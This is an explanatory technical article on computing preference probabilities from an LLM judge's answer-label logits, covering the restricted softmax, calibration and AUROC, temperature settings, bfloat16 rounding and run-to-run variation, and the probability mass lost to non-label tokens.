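# Reading preference probabilities from an LLM judge's answer-label logits

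## LLM judges and the probabilities behind their verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate the output of other models or of people. Benchmark builders use judges to decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and AI developers use them in training, where their verdicts replace human preference labels. They are used mostly because they cost less than human annotators. For the first version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chat models with a GPT-4 judge, 1,000 annotations cost about $300 and took an estimated ten hours with crowd-workers, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with the judge.

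In pairwise comparison, the judge's prompt contains an instruction, two responses to it, and a question about which response is better. The judge is told to reply with an answer label, a short string such as A or B that stands for one verdict. The main alternative is pointwise scoring, where the judge grades each response alone, say from 1 to 5.

Whether an LLM judge does better scoring texts one at a time or comparing them in pairs seems to depend on the model. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested open models of moderate size on machine-written summaries. When the models scored summaries one at a time, the best reached rank correlations with human ratings of only about 0.1 to 0.2. When they compared summaries in pairs, most models with 3 billion parameters or more reached 0.3 to 0.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang,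 Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested newer models and found that GPT-4o did better at comparing, while models of 7 and 8 billion parameters often did better at scoring.

### From logits to a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step the model processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and $V$ is the vocabulary, the probability that $t$ comes next is

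$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Every token gets a nonzero probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

The software that runs the model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can first sharpen or flatten. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

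Suppose two judges are given the same prompt, which asks them to compare two responses to the instruction "Why does bread dough rise?" Response A is "Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, and the dough traps the gas." Response B is "Yeast ferments the sugars and releases gas, which stretches the gluten." Both are right and neither is clearly better. The first judge gives the token A a probability of 0.52 and B 0.47, with the last 0.01 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The second gives A 0.97 and B 0.02.

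Under greedy decoding, both judges output "A", so storing only that letter records two identical verdicts. Under sampling at temperature 1, the first judge would output "B" in about 47 runs out of 100, and the second in about 2. An evaluator deciding which verdicts to send for human review needs to know that the first judge was split almost evenly between A and B, which the letter alone does not show.

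Wang and colleagues point out that most work with LLM judges has nevertheless used the text alone. Using the same judges, they compared taking the most likely judgment token with averaging over the probabilities of all the judgment options. Averaging gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 cases, but the size of the gain varied a lot. In pairwise comparison without prior reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with a known preferred response, rose from 89.7% to 90.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 58.9% to 68.6%. Ties account for part of the difference between the two methods, at least in pointwise scoring, because two responses often get the same whole-number score even when the underlying probabilities favor one of them.

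### Three routes to a graded answer

Reading the label logits takes the least compute of any way to get a preference probability. The evaluator runs the prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and looks up the logits of A and B at the first position of the answer. The evaluator ignores every other token and rescales so that the probabilities of A and B sum to 1. For the bread pair, the first judge gives response A a probability of 0.53 and the second gives it 0.98.

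Anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, but a company that sells access to a model through an API decides what the API returns. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows how to get the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities, from GPT-4o mini. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. It also reports that when a judge writes its verdict inside structured JSON output, the token probabilities are usually above 0.999, so they vary little between verdicts. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) covers only open-weight judges with at most 8 billion parameters, because frontier judges available through an API do not expose logits.

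When an interface returns only text, the evaluator can draw $K$ answers to the same prompt and estimate the probability as the share that favours response A. Liusie and colleagues describe this as the fallback for limited access. It requires $K$ generations instead of one pass, and the estimate is noisy. With 20 samples and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11, so the estimate cannot reliably distinguish an even split from a 60–40 lean. The estimate is also coarse near 0 and 1. If the true probability is 0.98, all 20 samples will favour A in about two runs out of three, giving an estimate of 1.

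The third route, called verbalised confidence, is to ask the judge to state a probability, as in "I am 80% sure". It works through any text interface and for almost any task. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists two drawbacks: the number changes with the phrasing of the prompt, and it conflates whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty with whether it expresses that information accurately.

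An evaluator can also combine these routes by asking for a stated confidence and reading the logits of the digits instead of accepting the number the model writes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that, with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, this hybrid separated right answers from wrong ones better than either plain stated confidence or ordinary token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar method, averaging over the digits 0 to 9, each of which stands for a tenth of the confidence scale.

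### Calibration and ranking

To check a preference probability, researchers first convert it to a confidence, which is the probability of the response the judge picked. For example, a preference probability of 0.2 for response A is a verdict for B with confidence 0.8. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5. Researchers then mark each verdict as correct or incorrect against a reference label, which in most benchmarks is a human's choice.

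Human preferences are an inconsistent reference for open-ended questions. In AlpacaEval's data, a single human annotator agreed with the majority of three others 65.7% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time. A judge with 69.2% agreement would be overconfident if it were 95% confident on every pair.

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the verdicts it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of verdicts in its bin:

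$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfect score on the first measure is zero. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes correct verdicts from wrong ones no better than guessing.

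The two can disagree completely. Imagine ten verdicts, six correct and four wrong. The correct ones have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, and the wrong ones 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. With bins one tenth wide, the sum looks like this:

| Bin | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 6 | 0.965 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
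| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 0.850 | 0.00 | 0.850 | 0.340 |

The judge is very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.361. Its average confidence is 92%, but only 60% of its verdicts are right. Yet the correct verdict has the higher confidence in all 24 pairings of a correct verdict with a wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Discarding the verdicts below 0.9 would remove all the errors and nothing else. The ECE also depends on the binning, and drops to 0.319 if all ten verdicts are in one bin.

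The opposite failure is also possible. If all ten verdicts have a confidence of 0.6, the judge is perfectly calibrated (its ECE is 0), but its confidence is useless for finding the four mistakes (its AUROC is 0.5, with ties counting as half).

Real judges show a similar pattern. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared label probabilities with stated confidence for the model Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. Both methods assigned confidence to the same verdicts, 73.1% of which were correct. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.146 against 0.239 for the label probabilities. But its AUROC was 0.497, no better than chance, compared with 0.658 for the label probabilities. The model showed the same pattern on two other benchmarks.

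Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, which seems too strong a claim for LLM judges. Someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of verdicts to a human reader only needs the verdicts ranked correctly, whereas someone who averages probabilities into a win rate needs the probabilities to be accurate. Their broader complaint about missing calibration results is harder to dispute, since they found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

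### Where the technique came from and who uses it

Reading a verdict from label scores is older than LLM judges. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) classified text by rewriting each input as a sentence with one missing word and matching each class to a word that could fill the gap, such as "Yes" or "No". They called this matching a verbalizer. The answer was the class whose word the model scored highest.

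In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira and colleagues (2020) trained a model to output "true" or "false" according to whether a document was relevant to a search query. They ranked documents by the probability of "true", computed with a softmax over the logits of those two words only. Retrieval scores fell close to zero when they instead ranked by the raw logit of "true" or by its probability under a softmax over the whole vocabulary.

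AI training took up the idea next. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues described a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. A feedback model saw a conversation, a written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers computed the log-probability of each option, normalised the two, and used the results as targets for a preference model, the component that later supplies the reward in training. These soft labels worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1, which Bai and colleagues put down to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated. (When the feedback model reasoned first, its probabilities ran close to 0 or 1 and needed separate treatment.)

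Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used much the same method at Google with the tokens "1" and "2". A label of [0.6, 0.4] trained the reward model to treat the first response as slightly better, whereas a hard label would have treated it as the outright winner. Both papers are old now and are not evidence of how either company labels its preference data today.

Researchers began using label probabilities for evaluation in 2023. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT models score texts from 1 to 5, but one digit, often 3, dominated the scores, and whole numbers produced many ties. *G-Eval* therefore multiplied each possible score by its probability and added up the results, so a judge split evenly between 3 and 4 returns 3.5. On a benchmark of human-rated summaries, this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5,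 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities then, so *G-Eval* estimated them by sampling 20 scores and counting how often each appeared.

Liusie and colleagues applied the label-word classifier to pairwise judging in the same year. They prompted a model to choose the better of two summaries and compared its probabilities for "Summary A" and "Summary B".

AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, used the method for a public leaderboard. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a single token, and the software converts the log-probabilities into a continuous preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the average of these preferences over 805 instructions. A model preferred with probability 0.55 in every comparison therefore has a win rate of 55%, whereas counting the judge's chosen letters would give it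 100%.

Both evaluation methods are still in use. *AXIS* (2025) uses G-Eval's probability weighting to score explanations of time-series anomalies, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches it. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the older workaround of sampling 20 scores. Researchers who train chat models still report AlpacaEval 2.0 results, as in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) and *SP^2DPO* (2026). The AlpacaEval leaderboard appears to be frozen. Its last update was in December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, which is a weak source because it is a software vendor's glossary page.

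Researchers also use pairwise label logits. Badshah and colleagues compute their preference probabilities from them, and Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, used the logits of "A" and "B" to measure how confidently Llama 2 sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Villuri and colleagues describe two less visible uses. Some evaluation harnesses, which run benchmarks automatically, score the candidate answers only against one another. Constrained decoding blocks every token except the permitted labels. Anyone who runs a judge through such a harness or with constrained decoding takes the verdict from the label logits, even if they never look at the probability.

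## Computing the probability from the label logits

Computing a preference probability from an open-weight judge takes one run of the model and one line of arithmetic. *SCOPE* (Badshah and colleagues) describes the method in an appendix, and other recent work reads judges' verdicts in much the same way. For example, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) defines a judge's verdict as the final-layer logits over the verdict vocabulary and applies this definition to 50 open-weight judges.

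### From prompt to probability

The evaluator starts by filling a prompt template with the instruction and the two responses. Badshah and colleagues used the template from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. It has the judge consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy and disregard the order and length of the responses. They deleted the request for an explanation because a judge that explains its choice first does not give its verdict in the first token.

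The software then splits the prompt into tokens and runs the model over them once. At every position in the input, the model produces a full set of logits that score the candidates for the next token. The evaluator only needs the set at the last position of the prompt, which scores the first token of the answer. It uses the tokenizer's ID numbers for "A" and "B" to find their logits in that set, then applies the restricted softmax, which is a softmax over those two logits alone.

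```
prompt = fill(template, instruction, response_A, response_B)
logits = model(tokenize(prompt))[last position]
z_A    = logits[token_id("A")]
z_B    = logits[token_id("B")]
p_A    = 1 / (1 + exp(z_B - z_A))
```

AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.llm_judge* (2026) is a short implementation that uses the labels "yes" and "no". Its judge predicts whether an AI system would answer a test question correctly. The function that runs the model can take several prompts at once and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens on the left. If the filler were on the right, the last position of a shorter prompt would be filler, and the code would read the wrong logits without raising an error.

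The token IDs need the same care. AIMS Foundations' template ends in "Answer:", so the code looks up " yes" and " no" with a leading space, which tokenizers usually treat as different tokens from the bare words. Badshah and colleagues' template has a related problem. It asks for the verdict as "A" or "B", so a judge that followed it to the letter would open with a bracket, while the recipe reads the letters. (A later section covers how to choose labels and prompts that avoid this.)

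### What the number means

With two labels, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_A}$ leaves a function of the logit difference alone:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the difference is 0 and approaches 1 or 0 as the difference grows in either direction. Solving for the difference gives

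$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1 - p_A} = z_A - z_B$$

so the log-odds of the verdict are simply the gap between the two logits.

Suppose the judge gives A a logit of 21.3 and B a logit of 19.1. The difference, 2.2, is the log-odds in favour of A. Since $e^{-2.2}$ is about 0.11, the preference probability is 1/1.11, or about 0.90, which corresponds to odds of about nine to one. In the bread example from the previous section, the first judge had log-odds of about 0.10 and the second about 3.9.

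The restricted softmax also has a meaning in terms of the model's ordinary probabilities. Let $Z$ be the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over the whole vocabulary, so that the full softmax gives $P(A) = e^{z_A}/Z$ and $P(B) = e^{z_B}/Z$. Then $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)} = \frac{e^{z_A}/Z}{e^{z_A}/Z + e^{z_B}/Z} = p_A$$

The preference probability is the chance that the model's first token is A, given that it is either A or B. Liusie and colleagues define it as the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B, and AIMS Foundations' code computes it the same way. The formula gives 0.90 when the full probabilities of A and B are 0.855 and 0.095, and also when they are 0.045 and 0.005. In the second case, the model has a 95% chance of starting with a different token, which the next section discusses.

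As with the full softmax, adding a constant $c$ to every logit does not change the probability, because the factor $e^c$ cancels. Logits of 2.3 and 0.1 give the same probability, 0.90, as logits of 21.3 and 19.1. If an API returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the evaluator can use them in the formula unchanged, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus $\ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ is the same for every token at that position.

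However, many APIs list only the few most probable tokens, and a label may not be among them. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, faced this problem when testing how well models choose between the three Bangla words for "you", which differ in politeness. They labelled the words A, B and C, collected the five most probable first tokens, and applied what they call a choice-restricted softmax. They gave any label missing from the five a probability of zero. With two labels, that rule would turn a strong preference into certainty. A more cautious evaluator could calculate a range instead, because a missing label cannot be more probable than the fifth token. If A has a probability of 0.60, B is missing and the fifth token has 0.02, the probability that the judge prefers A is between 0.97 and 1.

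### Greedy decoding and temperature

Badshah and colleagues run all their judges at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding. This determines which token the model outputs but doesn't affect the preference probability, because the evaluator reads the logits the model computes before a token is chosen. A judge with label logits of 21.3 and 19.1 has a preference probability of 0.90 whether the decoder takes the top token, samples one or doesn't run.

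The word "temperature" causes confusion because people use it for three different things. Sampling temperature, the decoder setting described earlier, affects a probability estimated by counting samples but not one computed from raw logits.

Softmax temperature is a number $\tau$ that the evaluator puts into the formula, dividing the label logits before taking exponentials:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/\tau}}$$

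The plain recipe has $\tau = 1$. A larger value moves the probability towards 0.5, and a smaller one moves it towards 0 or 1. With two labels, changing $\tau$ never changes the winner or the order of the pairs from least to most confident, but it does change any average of the probabilities, including a win rate.

Calibration temperature uses the same formula, but the evaluator fits $\tau$ to labelled verdicts so that the stated confidence matches the observed accuracy. A later section explains the fitting.

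Sampling temperature can still affect the result if the software applies it before reporting log-probabilities. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source inference engine, states that version 1 by default returns log-probabilities from the raw model output, before temperature scaling or penalties. The logprobs-mode setting has four options, which return raw or processed values as either logits or log-probabilities. In a processed mode with a sampling temperature of 0.5, the difference of 2.2 in the example doubles to 4.4, and the preference probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Processed values also reflect the top-k and top-p filters, which discard improbable tokens before sampling and could remove the losing label.

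*vLLM V0 to V1* describes how the training software PipelineRL needed processed log-probabilities but received raw ones after an upgrade. Switching to processed values removed a constant offset in the numbers, but not every discrepancy in training. A judge evaluation usually needs the raw values instead. If an engine's documentation does not specify which values it returns, the evaluator can send the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. If the gap between the two label log-probabilities doubles at 0.5, the engine applies temperature before computing them.

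### Ties and numeric scores

Some judge prompts allow a tie. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used two such formats, one with the verdicts A, B and C and the other with A, B and "tie". The restricted softmax extends to a third label by adding one more exponential to the denominator:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_T}}$$

If A and B still have logits of 21.3 and 19.1 and the tie label has a logit of 20.3, the probabilities are 0.68 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.25 for a tie.

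The evaluator must then decide how to treat the tie's 0.25. Counting a tie as half a win for each side gives response A a score of 0.80. Leaving the tie out and rescaling gives 0.90 again, because the ratio of A to B depends only on their two logits. These scores measure different things, so evaluators should report which one they used. Offering a tie in the prompt may also change the logits of A and B, so the judge might not have given 0.90 under a two-label prompt. Badshah and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out pairs that human annotators called ties.

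A third label also makes confidence harder to interpret. The winning label can have a probability well under one half, and the log-odds are no longer the difference between two logits.

For numeric grades, the restricted softmax over the score tokens supplies the probabilities for *G-Eval*'s weighted average, also called the expected score:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \, p(s)$$

Suppose the logits for the grades 1 to 5 are 12, 14, 17, 18 and 16. The most likely grade is 4, with a probability of 0.66. Grade 3 has 0.24, grade 5 has 0.09, and grades 1 and 2 together have about 0.01. The expected score is 3.82.

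This calculation requires rescaling the digits' probabilities to sum to 1. If the five digits together have only 90% of the probability and the evaluator doesn't rescale, the result drops to 3.44 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the response. On scales that run to 10, some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0", so the logit for "1" covers both the worst grade and the best.

An expected score is easy to rank by, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It also hides how the probability is spread, so a judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gets the same 3.0 as a judge that puts all of it on 3. In a 2025 refinement cited by Mukherjee and Sitaram, Lai and colleagues combine the score-token logits from several layers of the model instead of using only the last, and report that this improves agreement with human scores.

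### Why dividing the logits by their sum does not work

A simpler alternative to softmax is to divide each label's logit by the sum of the label logits, which also gives numbers that add up to 1. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both this method and a softmax at $\tau = 20$ in *Seeing the Big through the Small*. They asked language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, to see how closely the models' probabilities for the three options matched the spread of answers from 100 human annotators.

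For the running example, the second method gives 21.3/40.4, or 0.53. This result depends on the absolute level of the logits, although a language model's output does not. Subtracting 19 from both logits changes the result to 2.3/2.4, or 0.96, and subtracting 20 changes it to 1.3/0.4, or 3.25, which is not a probability. All three pairs of logits describe the same model behaviour, and softmax gives 0.90 for each.

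The two methods nevertheless gave similar results in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They measured the mismatch with human answers by KL divergence, where lower is better. Without human explanations in the prompt, Mixtral scored 0.433 with division and 0.434 with softmax, and Llama 3 scored 0.259 with division and 0.231 with softmax.

The likely reason is the temperature of 20. Let $d$ be the difference between the two logits and $m$ their mean. Dividing by the sum gives exactly $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{4m}$, and a softmax gives approximately $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{4\tau}$ when $d$ is small compared with $\tau$. The two results are close when $\tau$ is close to the mean logit. In the running example the mean is 20.2, and a softmax at $\tau = 20$ also gives 0.53.

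So the division acts roughly like a softmax whose temperature is the average label logit. That average has no meaning for the verdict, and it can vary from one prompt to the next. Chen and colleagues had reason to want flatter probabilities, but setting $\tau$ explicitly can also produce them. The same arbitrariness may explain why Nogueira and colleagues got poor search rankings when they used only the raw logit of "true".

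### Rounding and run-to-run variation

Mathematically, the preference probability is a fixed function of the prompt, so Badshah and colleagues describe their score as deterministic. On real hardware, the probability can vary slightly for the same prompt because computers do not always round numbers the same way.

Most open-weight models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. That allows 128 evenly spaced values between 16 and 32, so logits in that range are rounded to multiples of 0.125. In the running example, 21.3 becomes 21.25 and 19.1 becomes 19.125. The difference shrinks from 2.2 to 2.125, and the preference probability falls from 0.900 to 0.893.

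One step changes the probability most near an even split. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

| Logit difference | Preference probability | Change from one more step of 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0003 |

Near an even split, the probability can only be about 0.47, 0.50 or 0.53. The first bread judge has log-odds of 0.10, so if its logits were in this range, its probability would be either 0.50 or 0.53, depending on how the two logits rounded. Any large set of close comparisons will contain exact ties, so the evaluator needs a rule for them. The rounding steps are twice as large for logits between 32 and 64 and half as large for logits between 8 and 16. Converting the logits to a 32-bit format before the softmax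 does not help if the model has already rounded them.

Rounding alone would give the same answer every time, but results vary between runs because the order of the additions inside the model can change, and the order affects how the total is rounded. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, if the two small numbers are added together first, their sum is just large enough that adding it to 1 gives the next available value, 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the result stays at 1 because each is too small to change it.

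The order of additions can change when the same prompt arrives alongside different requests. Inference servers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites He and Thinking Machines Lab, who found that the size of a batch can change how the software groups its additions. Each calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control which batch a prompt is placed in.

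Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on token probabilities. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in bfloat16, repeating each configuration 50 times with different questions sharing the batch. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, as expected from the slope of the softmax. The questions came from a general knowledge test rather than judge prompts, but the arithmetic is the same.

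An example from Yuan and colleagues shows the size of the jump. Two greedy runs on the same question diverged where the two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, they had 46.64% and 46.65%. If the words had been answer labels, the verdict would have flipped, and a softmax restricted to them would have given "know" 0.53 in the first run and 0.50 in the second. The log-odds moved from 0.125 to almost exactly 0, which is one bfloat16 step.

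Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and Yuan and colleagues used two or four, so there is no good basis yet for recommending a particular batch size, but keeping it fixed seems sensible.

More precise arithmetic is a better-supported remedy. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of 500 maths problems, one reasoning model gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in bfloat16, but to only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The answers were long, and one changed token alters everything after it, so a judge that produces a single token should be much less affected. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles both memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights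 in 16 bits but calculates in 32, saving 34% of the memory. Another option is custom low-level code that makes the results independent of the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such systems give bit-for-bit identical output across repeated runs, also with some overhead.

Someone who uses a judge through a company's API can't apply any of these remedies. Ayyagari ran four commercial judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, compared with 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1.

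These figures include only changes in the written verdict, so they miss any movement in the probability that leaves the winner the same. Ayyagari also did not isolate the cause. Possible causes include rounding, differences between hardware versions and, in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a choice of parameters that depends on the other requests in the batch. The changes mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it in any of the ten runs. This averaging doesn't make an individual verdict near 0.5 more reliable, so for a judge running in bfloat16, a preference probability of 0.52 is best treated as a tie.

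## What is lost when the other tokens are dropped

The restricted softmax returns a preference probability for every pair, even when the judge was about to write something other than a label. Evaluators often want this, but the probability doesn't show whether the judge was about to write a label.

### What the restriction gains

A judge told to reply with A or B may write "A", "Response A" or "Both are accurate, but A is clearer". An evaluator who collects written replies needs a parser to turn them into verdicts, and a rule for replies the parser can't read. The first-token read takes the verdict from the label logits at the first generated position, so it needs neither and gives every pair a verdict. It also puts judges on the same scale whether their replies are short or long.

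Dropping the other tokens can also improve the score. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True), a confidence score from lm-polygraph, an open-source library for measuring how uncertain language models are. The prompt shows a model a question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The library reads the probability of the token "True" under the full softmax. On 500 trivia questions, that probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.473 over three Qwen3 models. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the average AUROC to 0.860.

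The raw probability did badly because it mixes how strongly the model favours "True" over "False" with how likely the model is to begin its reply with either word. The second quantity is the label mass, the total probability that the full softmax gives to the answer labels at the position read. On a second set of 500 questions, from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the smallest Qwen3 model tended to have less label mass when its answer was right. The restricted score had an AUROC of 0.674 on these questions, and the raw probability had 0.423.

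The restriction can also hurt. With Llama-3-8B on the same exam questions, right answers came with more label mass, and the raw probability did a little better than the restricted one (0.659 against 0.618). Label mass can carry information about correctness, but labelled data is needed to tell whether more of it indicates right or wrong answers.

### Two judges with the same 0.90

Suppose one judge gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.06, and another gives A 0.0009 and B 0.0001. Both have a preference probability of 0.90 for A, but their label masses are 0.60 and 0.001. If an evaluator sampled 1,000 replies from each judge at temperature 1, about 600 of the first judge's replies would open with a label, but only about one of the second's would, and the 0.90 describes only the replies that do.

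Label mass costs almost nothing to compute, because the model has already produced every logit it needs:

$$\mu = P(A) + P(B) = \frac{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

If an API returns log-probabilities for both labels, the evaluator can compute the label mass $\mu$ by exponentiating and adding them. Since $P(A) = \mu\,p_A$, storing $\mu$ with the preference probability $p_A$ preserves both labels' probabilities under the full softmax.

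Label mass varies enormously between models, even with a published judge prompt. Guo and colleagues measured it for the prompt of AlpacaEval 2.0 on seven open models. Three Qwen3 models had a typical label mass of 1.000 and Phi-3-mini had 0.94. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had 0.43, falcon-7b had 0.0007, and Mistral-7B had 0.000009. For the last two, neither label was among the five most probable tokens on any of the 64 items. Mistral's problem was a single missing space. Its chat template ends without one, so the model's next token begins with a space, and the labels as specified do not. Scoring the labels with a leading space brought its label mass to 0.994. (The restricted softmax would have produced a number for all seven models without complaint.)

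One way to keep the warning inside the score is to pull it towards an even split when label mass is low. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, includes a rule of this kind, which weights the model's option probabilities by label mass and gives the remaining weight to a uniform distribution. Applied to the preference probability of a two-label judge, the idea gives

$$\mu\,p_A + (1-\mu)\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mu\left(p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

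The first judge's 0.90 becomes 0.74, and the second's becomes 0.5004. The drawback is that a score near 0.5 can now mean either that the judge was undecided or that it had a clear preference but was about to express it in other words. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this ambiguity.

### When the missing probability could change the winner

Some of the missing probability may belong to other ways of writing the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions, at a time when evaluators usually scored the full text of each answer. In one example, the question is what someone should use to submerge themselves in water, and the sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model would be more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probability given to "bathtub" takes away from "whirlpool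 bath", so a wrong but common word such as "puddle" can score highest.

One correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability after a neutral prompt that leaves out the question, so that rare phrasings are not penalised for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing answers by this ratio instead of by raw probability raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. The correction lowered accuracy on some other datasets.

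An answer label such as A or B can appear with or without a leading space, in lower case, or after a bracket, and an evaluator can add up the probabilities of these variants. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) does this for a judge that answers yes or no, summing the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict before normalising. Pooling the variants can change which response wins. Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.20, and gives the same letters with a leading space 0.05 and 0.25. Reading only the bare letters yields a preference probability of 0.60 for response A. Pooling the variants gives totals of 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, which lowers the preference probability for A to 0.44.

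Nobody can list every variant, so it helps to know when the list doesn't matter. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple bound. The missing probability cannot change the winner if

$$1 - \mu < P(\text{top label}) - P(\text{second label})$$

because even if all of it belonged to the runner-up, the runner-up would still be behind. In the first judge's case, the missing probability is 0.40 and the gap between A and B is 0.48, so A's win is safe. In the worst case B would rise from 0.06 to 0.46, which is still less than 0.54. The second judge is missing 0.999 and has a gap of 0.0008, so its verdict has no protection at all.

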